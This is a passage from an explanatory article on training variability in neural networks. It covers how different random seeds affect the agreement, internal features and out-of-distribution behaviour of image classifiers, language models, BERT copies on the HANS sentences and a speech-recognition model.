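Training length also affects how much a tiny change alters the finished network. In a variation on the one-bit experiment, Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test photographs, and networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. After short training, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5%, compared with about 8.5% for different seeds. This supports the idea that hardware noise looked weaker than deliberate randomness in some experiments because training ended before it had fully amplified the noise.

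### Equal scores, different confidence

In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023), Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues built on Jordan's work by comparing how confident the networks were. They trained a small network 100 times to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. For each run, they compared the distribution of its confidence over the test photographs with that of the average of the other 99 runs. They measured the difference as the share of test photographs they would have to discard before a statistical test could no longer tell the two distributions apart.

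Two runs had similar accuracy and were about equally close to the average in their answers, but one was unsure about many more photographs. With further training, the runs kept getting closer to the average in confidence long after their accuracies had stopped improving much. The experiment is small and doesn't overturn Jordan's result about accuracy. But an engineer who uses a network's confidence to decide, for example, which cases a doctor should review can't assume that two runs with equal accuracy will flag the same number of cases.

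### Language models trained ten times

Pretraining a language model many times is expensive, so few sets of repeated runs are public. The largest is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten runs of each. The seed changes both the starting weights and how the training text is shuffled and packed into batches. Each run lasts 143,000 steps, and the team published about 7,000 checkpoints.

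Earlier sets of repeated runs are narrower. MultiBERT has 25 finished runs of a single BERT model. Karamcheti and colleagues released ten GPT-2 runs in 2021, in two sizes, the larger with 355 million weights. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with Llama 2's 7-billion-weight design in 2024, but have not published the intermediate checkpoints. Nobody has released repeated pretraining runs of models close to the size of current commercial ones, so the results below apply to small models.

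Van der Wal and colleagues tested the runs on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but the individual answers were not. To compare answers, the team used Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two science tests, κ between runs of the same size ended near 0.5. If the models choose each of four options equally often, two runs would agree on 25% of questions by chance, so a κ of 0.5 means they agree on about 62%. Two ResNet-14s that disagree on 10.7% of photographs from ten classes have a κ of about 0.88. Part of the gap probably arises because the questions are hard for such small models, which leaves more room for disagreement.

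Two of the fifty runs, both of the largest model (seeds 3 and 4), had loss spikes during training and a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on at least one test. Statistics of their weights departed from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. That could in principle give an early warning, but the team could predict the final score reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. Two cases are too few to show that larger models fail more often, but they do show that an average over seeds can hide a run that went wrong.

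### Runs that part and come back together

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared full predictions instead of top answers. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such list of probabilities, P, is from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens of P(token) × ln[P(token) / Q(token)]

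Suppose only two tokens are possible. One model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both models rank the same token first, so their disagreement is zero, but the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. The divergence would be 0 if the probabilities were identical.

The team averaged the gap between runs over 4,662 tokens of held-out text, for five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each model size, and tracked it through training. It went through four phases.

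| Phase | Steps | Gap between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Still give every token about the same probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Shrinks fast | How common each token is, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Grows fast | To use the context |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onward | Shrinks slowly, mainly in larger models | To continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text |

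The third phase is surprising because the loss falls steadily throughout, so each model gets closer to the true distribution of text while the models move away from each other. Similarly, if two walkers start together ten kilometers south of a town and end up three kilometers east and three kilometers west of it, both are nearer the town but they are six kilometers apart. The models start together because they all learn the same word frequencies first, and they separate when they begin to use context in different ways.

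Larger models reconverged faster in the last phase. The smallest models mostly stopped reconverging and finished about as far apart as they had been at the start of training, when every model was guessing almost uniformly. This suggests that a model needs a certain size before different seeds lead to similar predictions. The trend is based on five sizes, all small. The five seeds also include one of the two outlier runs at the largest size, which would tend to make the largest models look less alike than they usually are.

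Runs ended close together on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They stayed further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended further apart than they had started. Function words are also frequent, but a regression that included both frequency and word type supported the same pattern. The runs also agreed strongly on tokens that were very easy for the finished model to predict. Since names, numbers and technical terms are often rare, runs can differ greatly on the words that convey the facts even when the average gap is low.

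Fehlauer and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they scored the models on picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. The last two phases also appeared in MultiBERT, whose published checkpoints start too late to show the first two. The learning rate was still warming up in the early phases, which may affect their timing.

The κ figures look different because they measure agreement on multiple-choice answers. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the KL gap was already growing. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this peak is an artifact of all the models choosing the same wrong default answer. From step 10,000 on, κ stayed near 0.5, so the runs did not agree more on these questions even as their probabilities slowly reconverged.

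### Do the insides match?

Two networks could give the same answers but compute them differently. Checking this is hard because the order of neurons is arbitrary and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), early studies found few neurons that matched directly from one network to another. But Gurnee and colleagues reported in 2024 that some neurons have the same recognizable meaning in separately trained GPT-2 models.

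Separately trained networks look more alike when larger structures are compared. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied four separately trained versions of a language model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another. For each token in its context, they estimated how much each head helps or hinders its prediction. They then drew a two-dimensional map with similar profiles close together. Tokens of the same kind, such as numbers, word endings or repeated phrases, fell in the same parts of the map in all four versions, with some differences. This suggests that the runs organize the same material in similar ways, though the comparison is mainly visual and the model is tiny.

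PolyPythias provides weaker evidence. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read grammar, word types, sentiment and topic from the models' internal activity, and the classifiers worked about equally well for every seed. This shows that the runs store similar amounts of these kinds of information, though not necessarily in the same form.

The widely cited figure of about 30% shared features across training seeds describes sparse autoencoders, not the language models they are used to study. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025)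 trained several autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's seed. For Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of about 131,000 features, two autoencoders shared 30% of them. Because there was only one language model, the figure measures how repeatable autoencoder training is.

Paulo and Belrose used a strict matching rule. An algorithm paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as shared only if two separate matchings agreed on it and its similarity was at least 0.7 in both, where 1 means identical direction. The overlap was 42% for a dictionary of about 32,000 features on a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training raised the overlap. After nine seeds, about 35% of the features still appeared in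 only one dictionary. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single autoencoder misses some real patterns.

The overlap depends heavily on the type and size of the autoencoder. Earlier work with smaller dictionaries and a different design found more than 90% overlap on GPT-2. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average overlap of 93% for a dictionary of 15 features, trained with five seeds on a 7-billion-weight model.

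A failed match also doesn't always mean that an autoencoder found something different. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that did not recur individually from seed to seed still tended to lie in the same low-dimensional regions. For example, two pairs of perpendicular arrows can describe the same flat surface. If one pair is turned by 50 degrees, each arrow has a similarity of 0.64 with its counterpart, below the 0.7 threshold, so neither counts as shared. They also found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict its output. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

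The 30% figure can't show whether separately trained language models have the same features, because two large dictionaries of the same model may already differ that much. Any comparison of two models that uses such dictionaries has to allow for this. Using one fixed dictionary for every model avoids the problem, but it works only when the models are closely related.

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of post-training with the difference between reruns. They briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-weight language model, on sample outputs with several seeds, training only a small add-on equal to 0.37% of the weights. Using a dictionary trained on the original model, they recorded which features in one layer tend to be active together with which features in a later layer, and kept the 10,000 strongest links.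 Two fine-tuned models that differed only in seed each had about 180 links that the other lacked, compared with about 300 for a fine-tuned model and the original. The difference between two reruns was therefore more than half as large as the apparent effect of fine-tuning, although that effect was clearly real and recurred on Llama 3.1 8B.

Direct preference optimization, a gentler method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, gave a less certain result. It changed about as many links as differed between its own reruns, so a researcher who compared the original model with one such run could mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the method. Chen and colleagues point out that with four reruns, their test can't give a significance level better than 1 in 5, however large the effect looks. Rebuilding the list of links for the same model on a different type of GPU changed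 the list about as much as changing the seed did.

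## Why would networks with different weights behave alike?

Two ResNet-14s trained with different seeds end up with very different weights but tend to fail on the same photographs, so an explanation has to cover their shared mistakes as well as their correct answers. Researchers have proposed four explanations, which could all be true at once but lead to different predictions about inputs unlike the training data.

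### The training data leave little choice

When training data are plentiful, a single set of predictions minimizes the loss. Suppose that, among blurry photographs of a certain kind, 70% show cats and the rest show dogs. A network that gives each photograph a cat probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9. Any network that reaches the minimum therefore outputs 0.7, whatever its weights, and two networks close to the minimum have similar outputs. Likewise, Fehlauer and colleagues point out that language models that fitted the true distribution of text perfectly would all make the same predictions.

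The clearest evidence comes from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step with a trained network called a denoiser. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli trained two denoisers on sets of images with no image in common. When the sets were large enough, the two denoisers learned nearly the same function and generated images that were not copies of training images. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compares seven popular diffusion models and reports that they turn the same noise into similar images, despite different architectures, training losses and sampling methods.

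The way diffusion models are trained favors similar behavior. A denoiser learns the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that this direction depends only on the data distribution. The paper also finds that simple statistics, the averages and correlations of the pixels, account for much of the consistency between models. Two large samples of photographs share those statistics even if no photograph appears in both.

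The training data determine less of a classifier's behavior. A test photograph is rarely identical to a training photograph, so what the network learned from one applies to the other only if it treats them as the same kind of thing, which depends partly on biases built into its design. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli saw such a bias in their denoisers, which favored wave-like patterns that follow an image's contours even on image sets where those patterns were not the best choice. Data can also be sparse for some inputs, such as the rare tokens on which language model runs diverged.

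### Many weight settings compute the same function

Many different weight settings give the same outputs, so a large distance between two networks' weights doesn't imply that they behave differently. Some of these settings differ only in the order of their neurons, which is arbitrary, and others differ only in scale. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the output. Peleg and Hein (2024) point out in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that multiplying a whole layer's weights by any positive number leaves their ReLU classifiers' predicted classes unchanged.

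Other weight settings behave alike only on the data used to compare them. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found that several pixels were never used in any of their validation images of handwritten digits, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the measured behavior. Networks that differ in those weights could still give different answers for a digit written across one of those pixels.

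In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton compared networks that learned the same task by two routes. In one, training and test loss fell together. In the other, known as grokking, the network did well on new data only after a long period of overtraining. The tasks were modular addition, recognizing handwritten digits, and classifying snapshots of the Ising model (a grid of tiny magnets). In all three, the networks learned the same features by both routes. For the Ising model, for example, they learned to calculate the energy of a snapshot. But the networks differed by up to a factor of ten in how efficiently they encoded the features. This evidence comes from a conference abstract and covers three simple tasks.

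Duplicates show how two runs could reach the same function with different weights, but not why they would. The trained networks also aren't exact duplicates, since they disagree on some photographs.

### Some functions occupy more of weight space

Suppose a model outputs w₁ × w₂ × w₃ × x, where x and each weight can be only 0 or 1. Of the eight weight settings, only (1, 1, 1) outputs x, and the other seven always output 0. If the training data contain only x = 0, for which the right output is 0, all eight settings fit. A run that picked a setting at random would get the always-0 function seven times out of eight. Two such runs would agree on the unseen input x = 1 about 78% of the time (49/64 + 1/64).

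*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that real networks are lopsided in the same way, with simple functions taking up far more of weight space than complicated ones. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, then tested whether training follows the same lopsided distribution:

1. They trained a small network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images.
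2. They recorded each finished network's answers on 100 test images and treated every distinct list of answers as one function. That allows 2¹⁰⁰ functions, or about 10³⁰.
3. They estimated how often each function would arise if someone drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fit all the training images.

The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability for both SGD and random sampling. Functions found by both procedures accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs. The procedures also agreed well when Adam or other variants replaced SGD, and when the network classified film reviews.

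The figure of 10³⁰ makes this look more surprising than it is, because most of the 100 images were easy. If every run gets 95 of them right and the other five could go either way, only 2⁵ = 32 functions can occur. Consistent with this, Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, and Jordan later found the same on CIFAR-10. Stronger evidence is that SGD and random sampling gave individual functions similar probabilities, typically within a factor of ten. But the probabilities for random sampling rely on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

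Researchers can avoid the approximation by drawing random weights until a network fits the data. This method, called Guess and Check, is feasible only with tiny training sets. Chiang and colleagues used it in 2022 and reported that random networks did about as well on new data as trained ones. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks generalize well mainly because good solutions occupy more of weight space than bad ones. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 small networks and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and random sampling 82.8%. Those starting weights were so large that the loss nearly vanished as soon as the network classified the training images correctly, and learning stopped early. With standard starting weights, SGD averaged 96.3%, while random sampling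 did no better than before.

Accuracy also limits how much two networks can disagree. Two SGD networks with 96.3% accuracy can disagree on at most 7.4% of the images on average, while two random networks can disagree on up to 34.4%. Training therefore selected from a narrower set of functions than sampling by volume alone would.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explains the conflicting results, and compared the two methods on up to 600 images. Their networks had weights of only +1 or −1, and the smallest had about 76,000 weights. Checking all 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible networks is impossible, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and steers toward rarely visited combinations of training and test accuracy. They estimated how many networks have each combination from the steering needed to visit every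 combination equally often. Some walks ran for more than three weeks. The table shows the smallest network's test accuracy on handwritten digits.

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for all three architectures, on both digits and photographs of clothing, though it didn't always shrink between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues also found that the networks that fit the data became more alike in test accuracy as the amount of data grew. They conclude that the effect of volume emerges with more data. The trend is less consistent when measured as a ratio of errors. For one network on digits, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600.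 For the same network on clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

The effect of a network's shape is unsettled too. Peleg and Hein found that more width helped SGD but not random sampling, and that more depth hurt both. But *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that random sampling improves with depth in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network.

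Scherlis and Belrose separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one. In the strong version, training produces a set of weights exactly as often as its fit to the data and share of weight space imply. They consider this likely false for real networks. In the weaker version, which they find reasonable, the rule applies only between basins, so the chance that training ends in a given low-loss basin is proportional to the basin's volume. They support this with the finding that networks that overfit and generalized badly occupied smaller regions. Only relative volume can matter, though, since they put the chance of drawing at random a network that behaves like one trained language model with 31 million weights at 1 in a number with 360 million zeros.

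The weaker version would explain why networks can behave alike despite the sensitive early phase. A rounding error in that phase can change which basin a run reaches, but this has little effect on behavior if most of the volume belongs to basins with similar functions.

### Networks learn similar things in a similar order

Experiments by Arpit and colleagues in 2017 indicated that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize noise. If networks learn in much the same order in every run, the runs should pass through similar stages. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared these stages across 2,296 training configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimizer, data augmentation and seed. They saved each network about 70 times during training and described each of the 151,407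 saved versions by the class probabilities it gave for all 50,000 training photographs.

That description has 450,000 dimensions, but three captured 76% of the pattern of distances between versions, and 50 captured 98%. On the test photographs, they captured 63% and 95%. The routes differed most between architectures, less between optimizers and batch sizes, and very little between seeds. Large networks followed much the same route as small ones of similar design, only faster. Even networks that had first learned random labels, which gave them an unusual starting point, soon joined the common route.

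Trained networks end up close together partly because training pushes them towards the same correct answers. On the distance measure that Mao and colleagues used, a network that guesses uniformly among ten classes is about 1.15 (½ ln 10) from the correct answers. Apart from those with more than 10% training error, the finished networks were within about 0.02 of the correct answers on the training photographs, so they had to be close to each other. On the test photographs, some were as far as 0.58 from the correct answers, and different architectures made different mistakes. A map that covers the whole distance from guessing to near-certainty also makes the differences between finished networks look small, so networks that appear close on it may still disagree considerably on individual photographs.

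Networks that learn the same things early in training can still end up different. The PolyPythias language models all learned word frequencies first, then diverged sharply when they began to use context.

It is also unclear how much of the common route is due to the networks themselves. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) studies linear models, which follow similar routes, and argues that the routes are low-dimensional because of the task. If so, the shared route is largely another effect of the data.

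### Weather and climate

Small errors make it impossible to predict the weather a few weeks ahead, but they hardly affect the average July temperature, which depends on steady conditions such as sunlight and latitude. Similarly, no one can predict which weights a training run will reach after a rounding error, but the average accuracy over many runs and its spread are stable. The share of runs that classify a given photograph correctly is also stable. In Jordan's experiment, that share was 60.7% for one photograph, so a new run would have about a 60.7% chance of classifying it correctly.

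But the atmosphere never settles, so one long weather record covers most of the range of possible weather, and its average gives the climate. A training run is sensitive mainly at the start and then settles, so its later steps reveal little about the other outcomes the recipe could have produced. Estimating the distribution of those outcomes requires many separate runs, and PolyPythias has only ten for each model size. An outcome that occurs in 1% of runs would be missing from a set of ten about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

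Early events in training can also have permanent effects. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Achille and colleagues in which low-quality data did irreversible damage early in training but only reversible damage later.

The largest difference from weather is that developers deploy a single network, so its errors don't change from day to day. If it misclassifies the photograph that 60.7% of runs get right, it does so for every user, every time. The 60.7% describes the training recipe across many runs, while users see only one of the resulting networks. Averaging the predictions of several networks brings a product closer to the recipe's typical behavior, but takes more computation.

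### Inputs the data don't cover

Only the explanations based on volume and on a common order of learning predict that runs will agree on inputs unlike the training data.

| Explanation | Why runs agree on familiar inputs | Prediction for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful data | One answer minimizes the loss | None, because the loss never measures these inputs |
| Duplicate weight settings | Different weights can compute the same function | None, because nothing makes two runs end as exact duplicates |
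| Volume | Most weights that fit the data compute similar functions | Agreement, if one function dominates the volume |
| Common order of learning | Runs learn the same patterns first | Agreement, if those patterns decide the answer |

Neither prediction holds in every case. In the two-weight model described earlier, the weight settings that fit the data form a line, and the starting weights are spread along it, so no single function dominates and runs give different answers.

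Networks can also agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier ship example, if the blue of open water is a simpler pattern than the shape of a hull, both explanations predict that most runs will learn the blue and misclassify a ship in dry dock. Pakman and colleagues make the related point that whether a solution generalizes well depends on the data used to judge it, whereas a bias toward simple functions belongs to the network and its training. The experiments supporting the two explanations used ordinary training and test examples, so they didn't test either explanation's predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

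## When does a tiny difference grow into a large difference in behavior?

Separately trained networks can behave very differently when several rules fit the training data about equally well but give different outputs on later inputs. D'Amour and colleagues call the first condition underspecification.

### Two cues that coincide

Suppose a company trains a filter to flag fraudulent emails. In the training data, every fraudulent email has a link to an unknown website and a misspelled greeting, and no genuine email has either.

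| Email | Unknown link | Misspelled greeting | Correct answer | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | yes | yes | fraud | fraud | fraud |
| Training | no | no | genuine | genuine | genuine |
| New | yes | no | fraud | fraud | genuine |
| New | no | yes | genuine | genuine | fraud |

Run A's model classifies emails by the link, and run B's by the misspelling. Both score 100% on the training emails and on any held-out test drawn from the same source. On the last two kinds of email, A scores 100% and B scores 0%.

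The two-weight model described earlier has the same ambiguity, but it only preserves a difference between two runs. A deeper model can enlarge one. Code each cue as 1 if present and −1 if absent, and let the model pass each cue through its own chain of three weights and add the results. If the weights in the link's chain all equal u and those in the misspelling's chain all equal v, the output is

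u³ × link + v³ × misspelling

and a positive output means fraud. On the training emails the two cues are equal, so the output is exactly right whenever u³ + v³ = 1. With half the squared error as the loss, a step of gradient descent raises u by ηu²(1 − u³ − v³) and v by ηv²(1 − u³ − v³). The two increases differ only in the factors u² and v², so whichever weight starts out larger also grows faster.

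| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting u and v | 0.011 and 0.010 | 0.010 and 0.011 |
| Final u and v | 1.00 and 0.10 | 0.10 and 1.00 |
| Output, both cues present | 1 | 1 |
| Output, link only | 0.998 | −0.998 |

(For small steps, 1/v − 1/u stays constant during training, which gives the final values.) A difference of 0.001 in the starting weights has led to a confident prediction of "fraud" in one run and "genuine" in the other. A single rounding error would be too small to do this directly unless u and v started almost exactly equal, but instabilities early in training can first enlarge it by many orders of magnitude.

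An ordinary held-out test might not reveal the difference even if the two cues disagreed on some of the test emails. If they disagreed on one in 1,000, the scores of A and B would differ by 0.1 percentage points, less than the usual spread between CIFAR-10 runs.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found this kind of variation in models that had learned from ordinary language. Their task was natural language inference, judging whether one sentence implies another. A model can do this by working out who did what to whom, or it can use a shortcut and answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The shortcut wrongly answers "yes" for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

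Researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

On held-out MNLI examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. The table covers pairs where the correct answer is "no" but the word-overlap shortcut answers "yes", and random guessing would score 50%.

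| Construction in the first sentence | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase ("The tourist by the manager saw the artists") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause ("The actors saw the author who the judge advised") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction ("The doctors saw the athlete and the judge") | 12% | 45% | 72% |
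| Passive ("The student was stopped by the doctor") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A copy that scores near 0% on yes-or-no questions is consistently applying the wrong rule rather than guessing. But the copies' scores were spread over the whole range, and even the best did only modestly better than chance. So the copies probably relied on the shortcut to different degrees, and none of them had fully learned the grammar.

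McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that training could equally well reach, and that the seed determines which one it reaches. They expect that more varied training data, or a model with stronger built-in biases, would reduce the variation. They also conjecture that the copies would have differed even more if each had been pretrained separately.

Earlier studies found similar variation, but they used artificial training sets that deliberately left out certain kinds of examples. In a 2018 study, Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All scored above 99% on familiar inputs, but on the set of unfamiliar inputs where scores varied most, they ranged from about 0% to more than 90%.

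### Shared defects and varying ones

The passive sentences differ from the rest of the table because nearly every copy got them wrong. D'Amour and colleagues make a useful distinction between two reasons a model might fail on new inputs. The first is that a misleading cue can improve predictions on the training data. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse, so every run should learn to use it. The second is underspecification, where a model with the right rule would score just as well as one with the wrong rule, so training could produce either.

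Retraining with new seeds helps identify why a network fails. If reruns fail in different ways, the training data did not determine which rule the network would learn. If they all fail in the same way, the cause may be a misleading cue in the data or a strong bias in the network toward one rule, as when every run relies on the simpler of two cues.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this rate, which is 0.3 per day both when β = 0.8 and D = 2 and when β = 0.35 and D = 20. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but by the model's equations about 8% of the population would be infected at the peak with the first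 pair and about 58% with the second. Gradient descent returns one pair or the other depending on the starting value of D.

In several fields, neural networks that perform about equally well on a standard test can differ much more on other tests. The accuracy of fifty ResNet-50s that differed only in seed had a spread of 0.11 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. In another experiment, five BERT models were pretrained with different seeds, and each was fine-tuned 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models all performed about equally well but differed in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. One run's associations closely followed US employment figures, while another's followed them much less closely.

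Ten models for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs differed only in the seed for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. A second set of ten models, for diagnosing skin conditions, varied more within some skin types than overall. Some skin types had few photographs, so chance could explain most of that extra variation, though probably not all of it for one of the skin types with more photographs. A hospital with a new camera could therefore get a better or worse model depending on the seed, and would not see the difference in the standard test results.

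### Basins that match strategies

If the copies of BERT follow different rules, their weights might also lie in different basins. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the 100 models of McCoy and colleagues. It took the five best and the five worst on the word-overlap pairs and measured the loss between them on ordinary MNLI examples. There were no substantial barriers among the best models or among the worst, but there was usually one between a good model and a bad one.

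Juneja and colleagues sorted all the models into groups using a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any part of the straight line between two networks. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 1.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 1.0. No point lies above the line joining the two ends, so the ordinary barrier is 0. But the third point lies 0.3 above the line joining the second and fourth, so the convexity gap is 0.3.

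The models fell into two clusters. Those in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, though some used shortcuts based on it. Those in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Cluster membership predicted accuracy on the word-overlap pairs much better than the sharpness of the minimum did. Models trained to spot duplicate questions split in a similar way, with clusters that differed in how well they handled questions with rearranged words.

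Longer training did not bring the clusters together. Some word-overlap models near the boundary drifted toward the larger cluster, but models near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center. This suggests that engineers could detect a run's eventual strategy before training ends, and it fits the earlier finding that runs settle into a basin and stay there.

Basins and rules don't match perfectly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the two ways of dividing the 100 models as essentially equivalent, but Juneja and colleagues note that the relation is continuous. Models in the larger cluster that lie near the boundary behave a little more like the word-overlap models. The clusters also differ somewhat in accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples.

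Frankle and colleagues had found no relationship in image classifiers between barriers and how often two networks disagreed. One likely reason for the difference is that they counted disagreements on ordinary test photographs, where two rules that fit the training data tend to agree. Juneja and colleagues suggest another reason, that image classifiers may rely mostly on local textures while grammar depends on the structure of a whole sentence. Neither study compared barriers with behavior on unfamiliar photographs, so the question remains open.

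### Six seeds of a speech model

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) found the same pattern when fine-tuning Granite-Speech-2B, a speech-recognition system much larger than BERT. The system's encoder turns a recording into a series of numerical frames, a projector condenses the frames into fewer tokens, and a language model with about 2 billion weights writes the transcript.

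The researchers froze the encoder and the language model, and trained the projector and a small add-on to the language model, together about 53 million weights. They did six training runs with different seeds and the same settings, each going once through 460 hours of audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

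On held-out audiobook recordings, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of short recordings contributed by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The seed with the lowest error rate on the familiar audiobook data had the highest on Common Voice.

Some of this contrast exists because harder recordings leave more room for variation. The spread between seeds, as a share of the average error rate, was 1.1% on easy audiobook recordings, 4.7% on hard ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that the change of source explains most of the increase.

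In this experiment, the seed affected only the order of the recordings and dropout. Every run began with the same weights, including those of the projector and the add-on, because starting the projector from random weights had failed at this scale. When the researchers retrained four of the seeds without dropout, between 78% and 96% of the spread in the models' fairness remained, depending on the measure, so dropout was not the main cause.

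Data order is the obvious remaining explanation, but rounding errors also differed between runs because the researchers did not force the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, rounding errors alone made image classifiers differ about as much as a new data order did. Repeating one seed several times would show whether the same is true here.

The variation did not affect all speakers equally. On Fair-Speech, a collection labeled by ethnicity, age and other characteristics, the six error rates for Black speakers spanned 4.68 points. These speakers also had the highest error rate at every compression setting tested. The usual way to estimate uncertainty, resampling the test recordings for one trained model, gave an interval of only 1.76 points and so missed most of the variation between runs.

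Training on about twice as much data, 960 hours from a more varied set of audiobook recordings, reduced but did not eliminate the effect of the seed on most fairness measures. Going through the 460 hours three times instead of once increased the spread. A version with 8 billion weights showed a weaker form of the same pattern, 0.06 points against 2.66 across three seeds.

The study covers only six runs, one family of models and English, and it doesn't identify the rules that the runs learned. Underspecification is a reasonable explanation, since clean audiobook recordings contain little information about how to transcribe unfamiliar accents or speech in noisy rooms. But nobody has found a specific cue that the best run uses and the worst one lacks, whereas tests with the HANS sentences revealed such a difference between BERT runs.

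### Skills that only some runs learn

Runs can also differ because some acquire a skill that others never do. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) connects this to a debate about large language models, whose scores on some tests seem to jump suddenly as the models get bigger. Developers usually train one model of each size, so it's unclear whether another seed would have given the same result.

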